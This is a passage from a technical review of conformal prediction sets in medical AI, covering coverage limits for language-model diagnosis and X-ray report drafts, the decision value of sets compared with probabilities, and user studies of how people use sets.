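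They also looked for individual sentences that a reader could trust, by calibrating a cutoff so that all the selected sentences are correct for a chosen share of scans. For X-rays, a sentence counted as correct if it shared enough words, in the same order, with a sentence in the radiologist's report. "The heart is mildly enlarged" would therefore match "The heart is not enlarged", because four of the five words agree, which gives a score of 0.8, and a match required only 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee limits mismatches in wording, so a selected sentence may still state the opposite of the truth.

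### Diagnoses the model never generates

A classifier with too few calibration cases can keep its guarantee by listing every label, but a language model cannot list every possible answer. If the correct diagnosis is missing from all of the model's sampled answers, no rule for choosing among them can put it in the set.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, calculate the lowest error rate a method can promise. Suppose a developer draws 20 answers for each of 499 calibration questions, and for 60 questions none is acceptable. Even a set of all 20 answers misses on those 60. Conformal risk control, which they use for calibration, counts the new question as one more possible miss, so the lowest error rate it can guarantee is (60+1)/500 = 12.2%. A 90% target is out of reach, while 85% is possible. (Their own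 formula omits the extra 1 and would give 12.0%.)

The developer can then have the system return no sets, as Quach and colleagues' method does when no combination of cutoffs passes the test. Alternatively, the developer can accept and state a higher error rate, or limit the guarantee to questions for which the model generates the right answer. Limiting the guarantee can mislead doctors, because they cannot tell which questions those are. If the model generates the right answer for 60% of questions and the sets cover 90% of those, overall coverage is only 54%.

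*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) uses a small classifier to predict in advance, from the question, whether the right answer will appear among the model's samples. Coverage among the questions it selects depends on its mistakes. If 15% of them have no right answer among the samples, coverage for a 90% target lies between 75% and 85%. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, mean coverage was 74% for the selected questions and 65% for all questions, so selection helped, but the sets still missed the right answer for about a quarter of the selected questions.

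Drawing more samples raises the maximum possible coverage only if the model has some chance of naming the disease. Rare diseases are the most likely to be missing from the samples, and the usual scores make this problem worse. Li and colleagues score an answer higher when it resembles the other samples and when many samples share its meaning. A rare diagnosis that appears once in 20 answers is then among the first to be dropped, while a common misdiagnosis that appears 15 times stays.

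### Drafted X-ray reports

The Conformal Alignment method in the previous section approves some drafted reports and sends the others to a human. Conformal language modelling instead gives the radiologist several drafts, at least one of which should be acceptable. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) tested this with two radiologists in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*. MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text, wrote ten reports for each of 97 patients. The radiologists compared all 970 reports with the images, judging 12 kinds of finding and rejecting a report only for errors that mattered clinically. They accepted 39% of the reports.

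Earlier studies judged draft reports with CheXbert, software that extracts findings from the draft and the original report so they can be compared. Quach and colleagues required all 14 findings to match. With MedGemma, this left too few acceptable drafts to calibrate on, so Kontogeorgis and colleagues accepted partial agreement. They calibrated with CheXbert on 196 other patients and tested against the radiologists' judgments, aiming for only 70% coverage. Conformal language modelling covered 75% to 76% of patients but returned nearly all ten reports. SCOPE-Gen, a later method by members of the same group, returned about five and covered 67% to 68%.

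One run at a lower target returned all ten drafts for every patient, and 77% of patients had an acceptable one among them, so no method that chooses from these drafts could have reached 80%. This ceiling also helps to explain why calibrating on the radiologists' own judgments often failed. With 77 calibration patients and a 70% target, conformal language modelling found usable cutoffs in at most 6 of 100 random splits. SCOPE-Gen found them in all 100 with one score, but its sets averaged 8.6 of the ten drafts. Reading that many drafts to find a good one would probably take longer than writing a report.

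Another approach attaches a warning to a single draft. In *CONRep*, Elyassirad, Gheiji and colleagues (2026) first asked MedGemma yes-or-no questions about ten findings and built a conformal set for each. At a 90% target, 61% of X-rays got a single label for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), and the model separated diseased from healthy lungs much better on those X-rays than on the rest. For fractures, only 13% got a single label.

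They then applied the method to whole drafts, using a second model to score how well each draft's text matched the image. For calibration, they treated every draft as adequate, so the threshold marks the worst-scoring tenth of the calibration drafts regardless of how many contain errors. On new X-rays, the method marked 6%, 11% and 19% of drafts "highly uncertain" at error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The marked drafts resembled the radiologists' text somewhat less than the others did, so the warning has some value for ranking drafts. But the reported coverage describes the matching score, not how many reports are correct.

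How radiologists work with a language model's list of diagnoses is a matter for the section on studies with clinicians.

### From examination questions to patients

The results for diagnosis come mainly from exam questions, which include the right answer among a few options. An average set of 1.2 options narrows four candidates to about one, but for a real patient the model must produce the candidates itself, so it faces the ceiling described above. Exam questions also describe a patient in a tidy paragraph written to have one best answer, while hospital notes contain abbreviations, irrelevant history and contradictions. A threshold set on exam questions has no guarantee on such notes, and the drop to 83% between school subjects suggests that the loss of coverage could be noticeable.

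Patients also leave out information. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested the effect of missing information with questions from MedQA and AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. They compared each original question with a version from which another model, GPT-4.1-mini, had removed details needed for the answer. They also tested both versions with an added option to abstain. If set size reflects uncertainty, the sets should grow when essential information is removed.

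The prediction sets grew only a little when details were removed from the questions. Adding an option to abstain had a much larger effect for most models, though not for some, such as GPT-4.1. Part of that effect may occur simply because the extra option is one more label that can enter the set. The small response to missing details is more worrying for clinical use, since a doctor could get a short list for a patient whose history is incomplete. The remaining text and the options may still have pointed to the answer, or some of the removed details may have been less important than GPT-4.1-mini judged. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning improved abstention only a little.

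Newer models may also have trained on the questions and answers in MedQA, which was published in 2021. If a model has memorised the answers, the threshold will be too strict for real patients, as with any calibration on training cases. Coverage would still look correct in tests on other MedQA questions, because the model may have memorised those too. To avoid this problem, Kontogeorgis and colleagues used only X-rays from the part of the MIMIC-CXR collection that MedGemma's developers had kept out of training. They also kept only one examination per patient, which reduced 3,269 examinations to 293 but made the cases independent.

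A person or a program has to decide whether a free-text answer matches the true diagnosis. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share no words but mean the same thing, while "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" differ by one character and need different treatment. It is also unclear whether "pneumonia" should count when the patient has Legionnaires' disease, which needs particular antibiotics. The guarantee is only about whether the set contains an answer the judge accepts. If a system has 90% coverage according to its software judge, but the judge is wrong about one in ten of the sets it accepts and none of those it rejects, true coverage is 81%.

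For X-ray reports, CheXbert's agreement scores had no positive association with the radiologists' judgments. The best of the 14 automatic measures was GREEN, which uses a language model to count clinically significant errors. Its correlation with the radiologists' judgments was 0.70, which Kontogeorgis and colleagues considered too weak for it to replace the radiologists. The reference reports were also unreliable, since the radiologists rejected 30 of the 97 by the same criteria. Using clinicians as judges avoids these errors, but the two radiologists had to record 24 judgments for each draft, more than 23,000 in total, to obtain 97 patients for calibration and testing.

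## What a decision maker can do with a set

When a prediction set contains the correct diagnosis, the doctor still has to choose a test or a treatment. Advocates say a set should help doctors because they already think in differential diagnoses, a set names alternatives that a single label omits, and its size shows how hard the case is.

A doctor keeps a dangerous disease on her differential even when it is unlikely, but the basic conformal rule uses only probability. In the breathlessness example, the rule left out a lung clot with a probability of 12%. The doctor's differential also changes with each test result, while the set stays the same until someone runs a model that accepts the new result as input.

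A set names alternatives, but so does a top-three list or a table of probabilities, and the set may include labels no expert would consider, as in the cervical study. A set's length can also mislead, since most of the kidney models' one-label sets were wrong on American hospital records.

### The same set for a 3% risk and a 40% risk

Suppose two patients each have a suspicious mole. The model gives melanoma a probability of 3% for one and 40% for the other, and both figures are correct. At 99% coverage, both patients can get the set {benign, malignant}. A doctor who considers a missed melanoma nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should biopsy when the probability of melanoma, p, is above 10%, because 9p is then greater than 1 − p. She should biopsy only the second patient, but the two sets are identical.

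Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients, of whom 9,000 have a 1% chance of melanoma, 800 have a 3% chance and 200 have a 40% chance. With the basic score and a 99% target, the threshold is 0.97, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.03 to be included. The first group gets {benign} and the other two get {benign, melanoma}, which gives 99.1% coverage but doesn't distinguish patients with a 3% risk from those with a 40% risk.

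| What the doctor sees | Her best rule | Unnecessary biopsies | Missed melanomas | Total cost (9 per miss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Biopsy nobody | 0 | 194 | 1,746 |
| Sets | Biopsy everyone with both labels | 896 | 90 | 1,706 |
| Probabilities | Biopsy above 10% | 120 | 114 | 1,146 |

Using the sets saves the clinician 40 units of cost, while using the probabilities saves 600. With the sets, she biopsies all 1,000 patients whose sets contain both labels, because on average 10.4% of them have melanoma. If only 100 of these patients had the 40% risk and the other 900 had the 3% risk, the average would be 6.7%, and she would do best to biopsy none of them.

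The set would be as useful to her as the probabilities if she considered a missed melanoma between about 32 and 99 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. She would then want to biopsy at 3% but not at 1%, and the set's cutoff happens to fall between those values. Coverage targets are usually round numbers such as 90% or 95%, so there is no reason to expect the set's cutoff to match hers.

### What a signal is worth to an ideal user

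The table follows a framework from *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, by Jessica Hullman and four co-authors. A decision problem has an unknown state (here, the diagnosis), a choice of actions, and a loss for each combination of action and state. A signal is whatever the user sees before acting, such as a prediction set or a probability. The ideal user knows how often each signal occurs with each state, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. A signal's value is how much it lowers her expected loss compared with choosing the same action for every patient.

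Under this framework, the quality of a decision depends on the information available to the doctor when she made it. If lesions with the features she sees are most often melanoma and she follows this one up as melanoma, her decision was reasonable even if the lesion turns out to be psoriasis.

An ideal decision maker who knows the probability of each diagnosis, given everything she can observe, needs no other information about the diagnosis to choose. If she knew exactly how images relate to diagnoses, she could work out those probabilities herself, and a set would add nothing. Sets can therefore help only people whose knowledge is incomplete, which includes every doctor.

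A doctor can safely rely on calibrated probabilities only if she has no relevant information beyond the model's input. Suppose a calibrated model gives a mole an 8% chance of melanoma from a photograph alone, but among patients with that estimate whose mole changed in the past month, 20% have melanoma. If the doctor's cutoff for a biopsy is between 8% and 20% and she knows the mole changed, she should biopsy it. Hullman and colleagues would ideally want a prediction that stays calibrated when combined with the doctor's own judgement. Building one would require records of her judgements alongside the model's predictions.

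The same problem affects sets, since their coverage averages over patients whose moles changed and patients whose moles did not.

### How a real user might read a set

To make the best use of a set, a doctor would need to know how often each diagnosis was correct among past patients with exactly the same set. Hullman and colleagues describe simpler strategies that people may follow instead. Suppose half the patients with a certain kind of lesion have a naevus, a third have a keratosis and a sixth have melanoma, and one patient's 95% coverage set is {keratosis, melanoma}.

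| Strategy | Naevus | Keratosis | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the set and use prevalence | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Check expectations against the set | 5% | 63% | 32% |
| Treat the listed labels as equally likely | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Guard against the worst listed label | no probabilities | no probabilities | no probabilities |

In the second row, the doctor assigns the listed diagnoses a total probability of 95%, split according to their prevalence, and leaves 5% for all other diagnoses. The guarantee does not support her applying the coverage rate to one particular set. In the third row, she treats a 5% possibility as zero, as people often do with small probabilities. In the fourth row, she picks the action with the least bad worst result across the listed diagnoses.

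A doctor may also use the set as a starting point and consider related diagnoses that it omits. Or she may use it to decide what to look for first, which makes sense when there are hundreds of possible diagnoses and little time.

Someone who follows one of these simpler strategies could make worse decisions than a doctor who has no set and knows only the prevalences. Hullman and colleagues conclude that the set alone does not determine a single best strategy for a user who wants the lowest average loss. They don't reject sets for this reason, because people may not use probabilities ideally either. The experiments in the next two sections measure what people do.

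### Are the probabilities good enough to show?

Defenders of sets reply that the biopsy example assumes correct probabilities, which neural networks often don't provide. If the patient with a stated risk of 3% really had a risk of 15%, a doctor who trusted the number would wrongly skip the biopsy. The set {benign, malignant} would at least include melanoma as a possibility.

This reply is weak when there are two labels, because a hospital with enough cases to calibrate a set can usually use them to recalibrate one probability, and the set comes from the same model output. The reply is stronger when there are many labels, because the data needed to calibrate all the probabilities together grows exponentially with the number of labels. For the 419 skin conditions in the earlier study of disagreement among dermatologists, a list with a known error rate is a more realistic goal than 419 reliable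 probabilities.

### Guarding against the worst case

Another reply is that some doctors want to be fairly sure of avoiding a bad result, rather than to get the lowest average loss. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that prediction sets are the right tool for such users.

Kiyani and colleagues consider a user who chooses, for each patient, an action and a floor, the level of benefit the action should reach. The benefit must reach the floor for at least a share 1−α of patients, and she wants the average floor to be as high as possible. This kind of target is known in finance as value at risk. They prove that if she knows only the set, she should pick the action whose lowest possible benefit across the diagnoses in the set is highest.

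Their experiment used chest X-rays and the following benefits, which they drew up with AI assistance:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

For a patient whose set is {normal, COVID-19}, the lowest benefits of the four actions are 0, 2, 2 and 4. The rule selects the action with the highest of these, which is to order more tests. The benefit is then at least 4 if the set contains the true condition.

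The proof that this rule is best depends on several assumptions:

- The set is the user's only information about the patient.
- The sets have marginal coverage of at least 1−α, and α is below 0.5.
- The user can put a number on every combination of action and diagnosis.
- She wants the rule that does best under the least favourable distribution of patients compatible with that coverage.

A doctor who examines the patient does not meet the first assumption, but Kiyani and colleagues also prove a result that does not need it. Even a user who knew the full distribution of patients could reach the highest possible average floor by applying the worst-case rule to well-designed sets, so summarising the distribution as a set loses nothing for this goal. But these sets depend on the user's table of benefits, so they generally differ from the standard ones and may not come from any single score threshold.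 Kiyani and colleagues' method for building them performed better than applying the worst-case rule to standard sets or to the utility-directed sets of Cortes-Gomez and colleagues.

They also compared the new method with choosing the action that has the highest expected benefit under recalibrated probabilities. That policy took no action for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. At α = 0.02, the new method took no action for fewer than 10%, and its average benefit was less than 5% lower.

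The table of benefits probably explains much of this difference. If the only possibilities are normal and COVID-19, "no action" has the highest expected benefit until the probability of COVID-19 reaches 43%. Few doctors would send home a patient with a 40% chance of COVID-19, so the table understates how bad they consider that mistake. If doing nothing for a COVID-19 patient scored −100 instead of 0, more tests would become the better choice at a probability of about 5%. A doctor who worries about severe errors can give those errors lower scores in the table and keep using probabilities.

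The worst-case rule also depends only on the diagnoses in the set. In the mole example, it would biopsy all 1,000 patients whose sets contain both labels and none of the 9,000 whose set is {benign}, 90 of whom have melanoma. Value at risk limits how often the benefit falls below the floor, but not how far. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that average guarantees may not be enough in practice and leave guarantees for each diagnosis or action to future work.

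### Requiring the expert to choose from the set

The strategies above leave the doctor free to reject the set. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead require the expert to pick a label from the set. If she could choose a label outside the set, the result would depend on how well she judged when to do so. They compare the restriction to the systems that limit pilots' choices in normal flight, and accept that an expert should be able to switch it off in extreme circumstances.

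With this restriction, the coverage level becomes a setting to optimise. A larger α gives shorter sets, which are easier to choose from but omit the correct label more often. The best α depends on the expert, and the method finds it as follows:

1. Record how often the expert, working alone, gives each label to cases of each true label.
2. For a set that contains the true label, estimate her chance of choosing it as her usual rate for that label divided by the sum of her rates for all the labels in the set.
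3. For a set that omits the true label, count her chance as zero.
4. Average these chances over labelled cases for every possible threshold, and choose the threshold with the highest average after allowing for sampling error.

Suppose a dermatologist who sees melanoma calls it melanoma 70% of the time, naevus 20% and keratosis 10%. If she must choose from the set {melanoma, naevus}, her estimated chance of being right is 0.70/0.90, or 78%. In simulations, more accurate experts got longer sets, because they gain less from a shorter set and lose more when it omits the right answer.

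Straitouri and colleagues simulated an expert using people's labels for photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals. The simulated expert alone was right 94.7% of the time, and the three classifiers were right 92.8% to 96.4% of the time. With prediction sets, the expert's accuracy rose to between 98.7% and 99.0%, compared with 96.7% to 98.0% with the best fixed-length lists. The sets must therefore have contained the correct label at least 98.7% of the time.

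Nobody used the system, and in the main simulation the expert's chance of success depends only on the true label and the set. A blurred photograph that the classifier is likely to get wrong is therefore no harder for the expert than a clear one with the same label and set. If doctors and models tend to make errors on the same images, the real gain would be smaller.

### When the expert would have been right alone

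A doctor who must choose from the set will misdiagnose any patient whose set omits the correct diagnosis, even if she would have recognised the disease unaided. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call it counterfactual harm when an expert who is right alone would have been wrong with the system.

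Suppose a doctor working alone is right for 80 of 100 patients. With the system, she corrects 12 of her 20 errors but makes 4 new ones. Her average accuracy rises to 88%, but four patients are worse off.

A hospital can estimate the harm from prediction sets before anyone uses them, if it assumes that removing wrong labels from a set never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Harm then occurs exactly when the doctor is right alone and the set omits the correct label. The hospital can check both conditions in past cases that the doctor diagnosed unaided. Conformal risk control can then limit the average harm. With 99 such cases and a 5% limit, the chosen threshold may cause harm in at most 4 of them.

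Nobody can verify this assumption, because a doctor can diagnose the same patient for the first time only once. An experiment can test the weaker assumption that shorter sets containing the correct label make experts at least as likely to be right on average, but this assumption gives only a range for the harm. If the doctor is right for 80% of patients, coverage is 95%, and the misses are unrelated to her errors, the harm lies between 4% and 23%. Straitouri and colleagues report that the range is often wide.

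The study tested the method on data from people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. Every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm, and greater accuracy came with more harm. The most accurate systems exceeded a 1% limit on harm. The study counted all errors as equally harmful and included no medical images. In a clinic, the harmed patients would probably include some whose doctors had information that the model lacked.

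### Sets that a doctor and a model build together

In a newer design, the doctor writes her own list first and the model then edits it. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, set two requirements for the final set:

- **Low counterfactual harm:** if the doctor's list contains the correct diagnosis, the final set omits it at most a share ε of the time.
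- **Complementarity:** if her list lacks the correct diagnosis, the final set includes it at least a share 1−δ of the time.

Here, harm means removing the correct diagnosis from the doctor's list, whereas in the previous design it meant a wrong final answer. Noorani and colleagues prove that the smallest sets meeting both requirements use two probability cutoffs, one for diagnoses on the doctor's list and one for all others. Suppose the cutoffs are 0.05 for listed diagnoses and 0.40 for the rest, and the doctor lists melanoma, naevus and basal cell carcinoma. The model gives naevus 0.50, keratosis 0.42, melanoma 0.06 and basal cell carcinoma 0.02. The final set keeps naevus and melanoma, drops basal cell carcinoma and adds keratosis.

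To set the cutoffs, a hospital splits its calibration cases by whether the doctor's list contained the correct diagnosis, then applies the usual ranking rule to each group to get its cutoff. If the doctor's lists contain the correct diagnosis for 85% of patients, with ε = 5% and δ = 30%, the final sets contain it for at least 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 70% = 91% of patients. The second cutoff depends only on the cases the doctor missed, so there are few cases for setting it when the doctor is good.

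This design uses what the doctor knows without requiring her to state probabilities, and she commits to a list before she sees the model's. But once she learns how the model edits her lists, she may write them differently, for instance by proposing longer ones and letting the model shorten them. The calibration cases would then no longer resemble new ones, so Noorani and colleagues also give a version that adjusts the relevant cutoff after each confirmed diagnosis. Like adaptive conformal inference, it controls only long-run rates, and slow biopsy results would delay its corrections.

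Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, extend the design to a conversation in which the user and the model both revise their lists. Users then have to define what counts as harm. Suppose a doctor lists a lung clot at first and removes it after a reassuring test, but the patient does have a clot. Leaving the clot out of the model's next set counts as harm if the rule protects every diagnosis she ever listed, but not if it protects only her current list. The stricter rule guards against mistaken removals, but it can also keep diagnoses on the list that she had good reason to remove.

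The method keeps the long-run rates of both kinds of failure near the chosen limits without any assumption about how people behave, provided that the correct answer becomes known after each case. Language models simulated the conversations in the medical test, and human volunteers solved picture puzzles in the other test. Adjusting the limits changed the accuracy of the final answers predictably, but neither test involved doctors.

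## Experiments with lay participants

Probabilities helped the ideal doctor in the mole example far more than sets did. Several research groups have measured how much sets help real people, using paid online participants who name objects in photographs or sort short texts. These tasks need no training and have known answers, so collecting data is cheap. For *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people for £7,150.

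The results depend on whether the researchers compare prediction sets with no assistance, a list of fixed length, or the model's top label. The last comparison would matter most to a hospital choosing a display, since almost any system can show its top label with a confidence value.

### Sets against lists of three

Cresswell and colleagues published their design and planned tests before collecting data, then recruited 450 people for three tasks. Some identified which of 20 everyday objects appeared in a photograph, which was taken from an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds. Others chose one of ten emotions for a Reddit comment, or sorted a name in a Wikipedia sentence into one of 20 categories, such as company or politician.

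In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels and 50 saw a RAPS set. The researchers set the target coverage of the RAPS sets to the rate at which the top-three lists contained the right label in the calibration data. Neither display showed probabilities or the model's ranking. After 20 practice questions, each person answered 50 questions (100 for the photographs), learned the right answer after each one and earned a bonus for accuracy.

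The effect size d in the table is the difference between two groups' mean accuracy, divided by the standard deviation among people within a group. At d = 0.5, the average person in the better group is more accurate than about 69% of the other group.

| Task | Model's top label right | Coverage, lists of three | Coverage, sets | Mean set size | Sets against no help | Sets against lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
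| Photographs | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | d = 1.0 | d = 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | d = 1.0 | d = 0.7 |

Participants given prediction sets were more accurate than those given lists of three in all three tasks, and each difference was statistically significant. In the emotion task, participants with sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those with lists. The researchers replaced one planned dataset because many of its sentences were not in English, and they used a simpler statistical test than planned. Neither change is likely to explain why all three results favored the sets.

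Prediction sets did not reliably save time. People sorted names faster with sets than with lists of three or no help (d = 0.9 for both). Differences in the other two tasks were not significant, and in the emotion task people without help were fastest.

Every group, including the people without help, was more accurate than the model's top label on the photographs but less accurate on the emotions and the names. The model's top emotion was right 67.2% of the time, 8 points more often than people with sets. No group saw only the top label, so the trial can't show whether sets are better than a single label.

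This gap matters more because sets helped most when they contained one label, and a one-label set looks the same as a top label that the model is confident about. On those questions, a list of three added two wrong options. When the researchers replaced the photograph model with a weaker one, whose top label was right 61.1% of the time, fewer sets contained one label and the sets lost much of their benefit, while the lists of three lost less. Cresswell and colleagues credit both the shorter lists and the information about uncertainty, but their design doesn't separate the two.

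### Sets against a single label

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, compared top labels with prediction sets in a study of 30 people. All of them looked at 18 small photographs, half with the model's top label and half with a RAPS set that had a 90% coverage target. The researchers picked the photographs by hand. For a third of the photographs, the top label was wrong but the set contained the right one, which should have favoured the sets.

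Both groups were right 76% of the time. On the hardest photographs, people with sets scored 66% and people with the top label scored 64%. People with sets rated their trust in the model at 8.0 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 5.9 for the others, and found its output more useful. The accuracy figures don't support the claim in Babbar and colleagues' abstract that sets improve team performance over the top label, but with 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points.

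Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, ran a much larger preregistered comparison. They analysed data from 599 people, about 150 for each of four displays: no help, the top label with its softmax score, the ten most likely labels with scores, and a RAPS set with a 95% coverage target and no scores. Each person labelled 16 ImageNet photographs, 4 ordinary and 12 that the researchers had corrupted with heavy blur, snow or frost. People could choose any of the 1,000 labels through a search tool.

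Over all the images, people were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with the top label, 64% with ten labels and 66% with sets. The top label by itself was right for about 58% of the images in this mix, so people with any of the displays did better than the model or people alone. The differences between displays were larger within particular kinds of image:

| Images | Top label right | Right label in the set | Mean set size | People's accuracy with top label | With ten labels | With set |
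|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 40% | 90% | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | 100% | 100% | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 0% | 90% | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 10% | 90% | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On hard images, people did best with prediction sets, and on easy corrupted images they did worst with them. The advantage is less certain for the ordinary hard images in the first row, where the uncertainty intervals overlap. On easy ordinary images, people did slightly better with one or ten labels than with sets.

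Zhang and colleagues called an image hard if the model gave the true label a probability below about 0.49. The top label was therefore right for every easy image they used and wrong for most of the hard ones. In effect, the table shows that sets help when the top label is wrong and hurt when it is right. Users can't tell which kind of image they are looking at, so the overall benefit of sets depends on how common each kind is. By these figures, users would answer correctly more often with sets than with the top label if more than about 35% of the corrupted images were hard, counting shorter and longer sets equally. On ordinary photographs, where this model's top label is right 82.5% of the time, hard images are a minority and the advantage could easily disappear.

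Corrupting the images also damaged the prediction sets less than moving to a new hospital might. Coverage stayed at 90% or more on the images that Zhang and colleagues selected, because the sets grew. The participants never worked with sets like those of the kidney models, which were small and usually wrong on new data.

After the task, participants said how much they would pay, up to $8, to have the same display for another 16 images. On average they offered $1.70 for the top label, $1.84 for ten labels and $1.78 for prediction sets, differences too small to distinguish the groups. The displays had raised bonuses by only $0.86 to $0.98, so all three groups overvalued the help. Participants with prediction sets gained the most but did not offer reliably more than the others.

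### Does a longer set make people less accurate?

People usually do worse on questions with long sets, but the model gives long sets to difficult questions, which people also do worse on without help. To isolate the effect of length, an experiment has to show sets of different lengths for the same question.

Cresswell and colleagues made the prediction sets longer in the emotions task by changing the settings of RAPS, and recruited 50 more people to test them. The average set grew from 2.49 labels to 2.77, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People were about as accurate in both versions on sets of the same length, but the version with longer sets had fewer one-label sets. The comparison was not part of the original plan, and given the reported standard errors, the 2.2-point drop could be due to chance.

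Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used 1,200 photographs that earlier researchers had distorted with noise, each belonging to one of 16 categories. For every photograph, they computed all the sets that any conformal threshold could produce and asked people to choose a category from these sets. People were more accurate with smaller sets, except on very easy photographs, where set size made little difference.

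This pattern lets a developer find the best threshold from people's answers. With 120 calibration cases there are 120 possible thresholds, and testing each one separately would take many answers. Suppose a person correctly picks "boat" from a set of four labels. If she would also have picked it from any smaller set containing "boat", her answer counts as a success for every stricter threshold that keeps "boat" in the set. Thresholds that remove "boat" count as failures, because she has to choose from the set. If she picks a wrong label from a set that contains "boat", every threshold that gives a longer set counts as a failure. The method tests the middle threshold first, so each answer settles about half or more of the remaining thresholds, and about seven answers cover all 120. The new method found better thresholds than the earlier one, which predicts the expert's choices from her unaided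 answers. It relies on the same unverifiable assumption as the estimate of harm in the previous section.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that on hard corrupted images, only the shorter sets helped people, although the paper concludes that sets helped regardless of their length. Without help, people were right on 23.6% of the images with shorter sets and 52.2% of those with longer sets, so the images with longer sets were easier for them. Compared with no help, shorter sets of about 30 labels raised accuracy by 21.5 points, while longer sets of about 91 labels lowered it by 1.1 points, which is no real change. The longer sets beat the top label and the list of ten only because those displays made people less accurate than they were alone.

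People often fail to find the right label even when a long set contains it. The sets for hard corrupted images contained the right label 90% of the time, but people chose it for only about half of these images.

### When the display leads people astray

The adoption rate is the share of answers that people choose from the display. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, people with sets had adoption rates of 95% for the photographs, 92% for the emotions and 99% for the names. The screen had shown them coverage rates of 94%, 92% and 98%. With lists of three, the adoption rates were 97%, 94% and 99%. The researchers suggest that sets of varying length may better convey when to trust the model.

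The match between adoption and stated coverage is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who rejected 6% of the sets at random would also match a stated rate of 94%. On the emotion questions, 92% of answers came from the set but only 59.1% were right, so at least about a third of all answers were wrong labels from the set. Participants also read that there was "a 92% probability the answer is one of" the listed labels, which treats the average coverage across questions as the probability for a single question.

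Babbar and colleagues looked at what happens when a set contains only wrong labels. They recruited 60 more people to test a system that learns which photographs to leave to a person and shows sets only for the rest. The standard sets for three of the 15 photographs lacked the right label. The group that saw those sets chose one of the wrong labels 93% of the time. The other group saw no sets for these photographs and, judging by the overall figures, was right about 28% of the time.

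For the other 12 photographs, both groups saw sets containing the right label, but the new system's sets were shorter. People labelled 88% of these photographs correctly with the shorter sets and 81% with the standard ones, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers had again chosen photographs to suit the comparison, this time ones where the new system gave shorter sets. The 93% therefore shows how strongly a bad set can mislead people, but not how often this would happen in practice.

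Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested whether people avoid such errors when they are free to reject the set. Some participants could choose "Other" and enter a label outside the set, while others had to choose from it. Those who had to choose from the set were more accurate at every useful coverage level. Participants working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model was right 84.8% of the time.

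Letting people answer outside the prediction set can lower their accuracy. At 95% coverage, leaving the set can help with only 5 photographs in 100. A person who leaves it for ten photographs, without being able to tell which sets are wrong, will on average answer at least nine of them incorrectly. The freedom to leave helps only people who are good at recognising a bad set, and these volunteers apparently were not. But requiring people to choose from the set harms some who would have been right alone. Straitouri and colleagues measured this harm, which does not show up in average accuracy.

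A newer experiment with language models found a similar dependence on the model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested volunteers on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. For the questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, rather than a conformal set.

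The two suggestions raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on 122 test questions. The model alone scored 37.7%, so people with the suggestions beat it by less than one question. The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues also found that people tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

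A correct label in the set helps a patient only if someone chooses it. If doctors anchor on the first label as these volunteers did, a high rescue rate will overstate the benefit to patients, and listing labels in order of probability may make the problem worse.

### Why the results differ

Cresswell and colleagues found that people did better with prediction sets than with lists of three labels in all three tasks, while Zhang and colleagues found that people did worse with sets than with lists of ten on easy images. Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between these lists. Cresswell and colleagues' lists had no probabilities, so they gave people no reason to prefer one label over the other two. Zhang and colleagues' lists included scores, and many of the people who said they trusted these predictions relied on labels with a high score. A person who sees a score of 95% can ignore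 the other nine labels. Zhang and colleagues' sets had no scores, so their results can't show how people would do with a set and probabilities together.

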